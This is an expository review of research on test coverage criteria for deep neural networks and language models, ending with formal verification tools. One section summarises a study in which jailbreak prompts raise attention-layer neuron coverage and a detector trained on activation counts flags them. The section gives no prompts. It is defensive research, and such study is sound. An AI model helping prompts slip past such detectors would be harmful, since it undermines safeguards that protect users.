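The same group reached a more favourable conclusion in a revised and extended version of the study. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020, revised 2023), in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, used ten combinations of network and dataset and again fixed the size of the suites, this time at 800 inputs. (Ming Yan led this study, and Shenao Yan the one on DeepHunter.)

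The revised study added little evidence that neuron coverage predicts errors. In test suites that included every class, neuron coverage correlated above 0.4 with the share of wrong outputs in only 2 of 30 cases. Both involved networks that predict steering angles. For one of these networks, the correlation was 0.65 when the altered images had parts blocked out and −0.76 when they had different lighting.

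Surprise coverage, which Kim and colleagues had proposed, did much better. It is based on how unusual the network's activations are for an input, compared with its activations on the training data. A test suite's score is the share of the range of these "surprise" values that it reaches. Yan, Chen and colleagues call it non-structural, because it doesn't record which parts of the network the tests exercised. In 27 of the 30 cases, one version had a correlation above 0.4 with the share of errors. But the tester has to set an upper limit on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs, and the result depends heavily on this limit. In the 2020 version of the study, a limit that excluded the most surprising 10% of inputs changed one correlation for ResNet-20 from 0.71 to −0.86.

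Neuron coverage did correlate with the variety of inputs. Yan, Chen and colleagues kept the size of the suites and the share of errors fixed, and varied the number of classes from which the inputs came. Across six image classifiers and four attacks, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of classes was never below 0.65 and often above 0.95. The underlying data are noisier than these figures suggest, because the researchers calculated each correlation from the median coverage at each of ten levels of diversity, which hides the differences between individual suites. Still, the results are much stronger evidence than DeepXplore's 200 pairs of digits that coverage measures variety between classes. Surprise coverage had no clear relationship with the number of classes.

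When the inputs came from only a tenth of the classes, neuron coverage also tracked errors, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.96. Yan, Chen and colleagues' explanation is that when a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the picture probably activates some of the neurons that usually respond to dogs. Those neurons count as newly covered in a suite that contains only cats, but in a suite with every class, pictures of dogs have already covered them. Coverage therefore seems to track these errors only because they add variety to a suite that has very little.

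They recommend using the two kinds of coverage in turn. A tester would first use structural coverage to generate varied errors from inputs of one class at a time, then use surprise coverage to find more errors from that set. They tried the structural step on LeNet-5 and found more errors when the 200 starting images came from fewer classes. Coverage guided the search in every run they describe, so the experiment shows which starting images suit the method but doesn't test whether coverage guidance works better than a search without it. If all the starting images belong to one known class, a tester can also recognise an error without measuring coverage, by checking whether the network still predicts that class.

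*Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) similarly found that some neuron coverage measures are useful for judging how comprehensive a test set is, but that they are not robust enough.

### Natural inputs and distinct faults

Because natural errors are rare, most of these studies relied on adversarial examples, and the choice of attack can change the result. On LeNet-5, Yan, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between boundary coverage and errors with the Carlini-Wagner attack, but 0.51 with the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method changes an image in a single step without trying to minimize the change, so its images tend to be further from natural ones and more easily push neurons outside their usual ranges. Such a positive correlation may only mean that the criterion detects unnatural images.

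The studies' results also differ because some count wrong outputs and others count the distinct faults behind them. Yan, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate errors by cause, which would have taken a lot of manual work.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues automated this step in a 2021 study that appeared in a journal in 2023. They collected the inputs that a network misclassified and described each one by its visual features, true class and predicted class. A clustering algorithm then grouped similar inputs, and each group counted as one fault. A test suite's score was the number of groups with at least one input in the suite.

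They compared this score with coverage and with measures of how diverse the inputs are. The most successful of these, geometric diversity, uses a separate, already trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers that describes its features. With these lists as the rows of a matrix V, the diversity of a suite S is

GD(S) = det(V · Vᵀ)

The determinant, det, is the square of the volume that the rows span. Two nearly identical images have rows that point in almost the same direction, so the volume is close to zero. The rows of images with very different features span a large volume. The calculation needs neither labels nor access to the network under test.

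In experiments with natural inputs on four datasets and five networks, geometric diversity was a much better indicator of the number of faults than the coverage criteria, and faster to calculate. This is the most direct evidence that coverage is a poor guide to distinct faults in ordinary use. The size of diversity's advantage is less certain because the researchers used features from a pretrained image network both to measure diversity and to group the errors into faults. A test suite that is diverse in those features is likely to reach more groups for that reason alone.

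DeepGini, which Feng, Shi and colleagues published in 2020, uses only the network's outputs. It doesn't score a whole suite, but ranks individual inputs so that people can label the most suspicious ones first. If pₖ is the probability that the network assigns to class k, an input's score is

1 − Σ pₖ²

An input gets a DeepGini score of 0.5 if the network splits its probability equally between two classes, and about 0.04 if the network gives 98% to one class and 2% to another. Feng and colleagues found that ranking inputs from highest score to lowest put misclassified inputs nearer the top than coverage-based rankings did, and took less time. Retraining on the highest-ranked inputs also improved the networks more. But DeepGini ranks confident mistakes near the bottom, and it doesn't account for variety, so the inputs at the top may be many examples of the same fault.

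## New criteria, language models and Jana's work on verification, to 2026

Geometric diversity and DeepGini do not measure the hidden neurons of the network under test. Other researchers still expected those neurons to indicate how good a test suite is, and blamed the poor results on how the older criteria count them. The best-known attempt to fix this is Neural Coverage (NLC), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yuan, Pang and Wang introduced it in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) and presented the work at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2023. NLC measures how widely each layer's outputs vary over the test suite, rather than whether each neuron is active.

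### From counting neurons to covariance

Yuan and colleagues object that a threshold reduces a neuron's continuous output to a yes or no, even though a neuron below the threshold can still affect the network's answer. Like Harel-Canada and colleagues, they also object to counting neurons one at a time, because the neurons in a layer work together.

They therefore set eight requirements for a coverage criterion. Four concern what it measures: the exact outputs, the correlations between neurons, the distribution of a layer's outputs, and the density of that distribution (where outputs cluster and where they are rare). The other four are practical. A criterion should be able to use the training data as a starting point, run as matrix operations, need little computation to update when a new input arrives, and have no settings to choose, such as a threshold. By their count, neuron coverage meets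 three of the practical requirements and none of the others, while NLC meets all eight. They do not require that a criterion predict errors or that its score never fall when a tester adds tests.

For a test suite T, the score is

NLC(T) = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |covₗ(i, j)|

Here mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, and covₗ(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j in that layer. The covariance is the product of the two neurons' deviations from their own averages, averaged over all inputs in the suite. For i = j, it is the neuron's variance. The score is high if outputs spread widely and neurons vary together. If every input produced the same outputs, all above the threshold, neuron coverage would be 100% and NLC would be zero.

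In one test, Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 ordinary test images with noisy copies of only 100 of them. The table shows how much coverage each set added beyond that of the training images, for the photo classifier ResNet50 on CIFAR10.

| Suite | Added neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | Added NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 test images | 2.15 points | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 2.52 points | 0.05 |
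| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 4.54 points | 0.47 |

The varied suite scored highest on NLC and lowest on neuron coverage. However, measuring only the coverage a suite adds beyond the training images puts ordinary test images at a disadvantage. They resemble the training images and so add little, while noise can push neurons to outputs that the training images never produced. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that, in suites of equal size, neuron coverage tracks the number of classes.

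NLC also did well as a target for generating tests. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly altered images, for example by rotating or blurring them, and kept only those that raised a given score. On CIFAR10, the search guided by NLC kept 10,000 images, and ResNet50 misclassified 8,716 of them. A random search, which kept every image, produced 4,730 errors among 10,000. The search guided by neuron coverage kept only 1,817 images, of which ResNet50 misclassified 1,063. NLC's images also scored best for naturalness, although the random search's images probably looked less natural because it had no limit on the size of its changes. This is much better evidence for a coverage score as a target than DeepXplore's experiment, but it comes from a single type of network on two datasets.

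### When more tests lower the score

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed critique by five researchers, two of whom had earlier proposed surprise coverage. They accept that the experiment on generating tests was properly designed, but object mainly that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage criterion.

Suppose a neuron outputs +10 on one input and −10 on another. The average is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. If a tester adds two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5, the variance falls to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the larger suite gets a lower score even though it contains every test in the smaller one.

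Yuan and colleagues had noticed that variance can fall, so they update the score only when new inputs raise it. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two inputs don't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to only 62.5. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR10, and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences of this size would not change the ranking in the table above, where the scores differ by a factor of two or more, but they matter to a tester comparing two similar suites.

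NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum because testing cannot rule out every error, and they advise developers to push the score as high as they can. Plain neuron coverage avoids all three problems, because extra tests never lower it, their order makes no difference, and it cannot exceed 100%. Its maximum is still a poor stopping point, because the CIFAR10 training images alone cover every neuron in ResNet50 at a threshold of 0.2.

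Another problem is that NLC adds up the scores of all the layers. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case. In these classifiers, that layer produces the class scores, so NLC depends mostly on the network's outputs rather than its hidden layers. The researchers recommend reporting each layer's score separately.

They also suggest replacing the sum of covariances with the determinant, which geometric diversity also uses, because layers with different patterns of correlation can have the same sum. But the determinant of a layer's covariance matrix is zero if the layer has at least as many neurons as the suite has inputs, or if even one neuron's output never changes. With a small suite, many layers would score zero however varied the inputs were.

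Finally, Kim and colleagues object to the assumption Yuan and colleagues used to judge the criteria, that a more diverse test suite, or one that exposes more errors, should always get higher coverage. They reply that a suite full of unusual cases can be diverse and expose many errors while leaving ordinary cases untested. This is a good reason not to define coverage as diversity, but their counterexamples are less convincing. In one, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced almost the same average distribution of activations as the whole test set. A random sample will usually have similar averages to the whole set even if it is less varied.

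In the other, they made 101 deliberately faulty networks and compared ordinary images with images whose adversarial noise was too weak to change the original network's answer. The noisy images exposed 46 of the faulty networks and the ordinary images 44, a difference too small to support a strong conclusion.

Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence for a criterion, and the field has not agreed on an answer. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of research on coverage and test generation, describes the existing studies as "methodologically fragmented".

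### Coverage in language models

Most studies of coverage used image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the criteria on language models built on the transformer, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). They compared neuron coverage with three of the finer criteria from *DeepGauge*, two versions of NLC, and a criterion based on causal links between neurons. The models date from 2018 to 2023 and have 12 million to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Ren and colleagues trained them further on specific tasks, mainly classifying text, so it is unclear how far the results apply to open-ended conversation.

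To see whether coverage responds to errors, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added 5,000 altered copies that caused errors, or 5,000 with similar alterations that left the answer unchanged. This design separates the effect of an error from the effects of a larger suite and of unusual spelling. On average, the copies that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 percentage points more than the harmless ones. (The results section also gives a figure of 0.28.)

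Neuron coverage did somewhat better on decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA. At a threshold of 0.75, it rose by 4.1 points with the errors and 1.9 with the harmless copies. For the other two types of transformer, the difference was only 0.2 points. The differences may be small because Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. If an attack changes a single word, averaging can hide a neuron's strong response to that word.

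The criteria were much better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with two suites of slightly altered copies of a small subset, one the same size and one larger. They expected the real texts to score highest and the smaller suite of copies lowest, and reported this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion setting. One of the 26, NLC on the model T5, does not fit that order. Most of the failures involve the larger suite of copies. Compared with the suite of equal size, the real texts scored higher in 30 combinations and tied in the other three.

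The criteria also ranked suites correctly by the variety of their categories in 30 of 33 combinations. For example, BERT's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 67.5% for 5,000 texts from one category and 83.0% for 5,000 texts from two. These results extend the earlier evidence on images to text, though the differences in variety were large and easy to detect.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide test generation. When they altered classification texts at random, they found 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts. Guiding the alterations by neuron coverage produced 1,604, an increase of 0.15 percentage points that could easily be due to chance. Guiding them by neuron coverage, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage together produced 2,045, or 4.56 points more than random alteration. The abstract also gives the 4.56 figure, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which does not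 match any of the reported results.

Even the larger gain may not come from coverage. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the random method altered only the original texts, while the guided method also made further changes to altered texts that had raised coverage. Its texts could therefore accumulate more changes, which would make errors more likely. A fairer baseline would have kept the same number of randomly chosen altered texts and continued to alter those.

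### Detecting jailbreaks is a different task

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a much stronger signal inside language models. They looked at jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content that it should refuse. They tested four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. The models' outputs differed so much in scale that they set the activation threshold at 0.1 for the smallest model and 50 for the largest.

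When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of 1,500 ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, neuron coverage rose by 5% to 18% in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Coverage in the other main type of layer rose or fell by less than 2%. Adding 500 paraphrases of ordinary prompts to the original suite raised coverage in the attention layers by only about 3%, so repetition had little effect on the measure.

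They then built a jailbreak detector for three of the models. They counted the neurons that each prompt activated in each attention layer, and trained a small network on the counts for 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks. The detector's accuracy averaged 93.61% over the three models and six sets of test prompts. It did less well on ordinary questions from a dataset not used in training, wrongly flagging 5% to 18% of them, depending on the model.

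This shows that activation patterns contain useful information about prompts, but not that coverage measures whether testing is adequate. The detector classifies one prompt at a time, having learned from labeled examples which counts are typical of jailbreaks. A coverage score is calculated for a whole suite without such labels, on the assumption that more coverage is better. The detector might easily flag a thousand nearly identical jailbreaks, but a test suite made up of them would miss every other way the model can fail.

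The detector doesn't necessarily recognise failures either. Two of the three models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training for a jailbreak to overcome, but the detector was still 95% and 92% accurate on them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may raise coverage in such models because the prompts often use unusual templates and instructions. The detector may have learned to recognise those templates and instructions.

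### Proofs about every input in a region

Jana has also worked on formal verification, which aims to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a defined region. Jana, Shiqi Wang and others published two verification tools, ReluVal and Neurify, in 2018. Both came before the main critiques of neuron coverage, so neither was a response to them. A third method, β-CROWN, followed in 2021.

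A typical region contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel. The tool tries to prove that the network scores the correct class highest for every image in the region. To do this, it calculates bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer, instead of running the network on individual images.

Simple limits are often too loose. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both output x, and the next neuron subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but a tool that tracks only the range of each output can limit the difference only to between −1 and 1. ReluVal reduces this problem by keeping a formula for each neuron in terms of the input, so that x − x cancels. If the limits are still too loose, it splits the region into smaller parts and checks each one.

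ReLU neurons make this harder. If a neuron's sum z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the tool doesn't know whether the neuron will be active. Neurify keeps a linear formula by using the fact that

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

When such limits are not tight enough, a tool can split the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. β-CROWN includes these splits efficiently when it calculates the limits, so it can check many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

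A successful proof rules out errors on every input in the region, including inputs nobody has tried. No coverage score can guarantee this, because even full neuron coverage can leave most combinations of active and inactive neurons untested, while the proof accounts for every combination that can occur in the region.

However, the guarantee applies only to the chosen region and property. Nobody has a formula that describes every possible picture of a stop sign, so many proofs concern small changes to particular images, and someone still has to know the right answer for the original image. A proof about slightly darker versions of one road photograph does not cover a different road, where a tester still has to choose which images to try. Very large networks are also hard to verify because, in the worst case, each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases.
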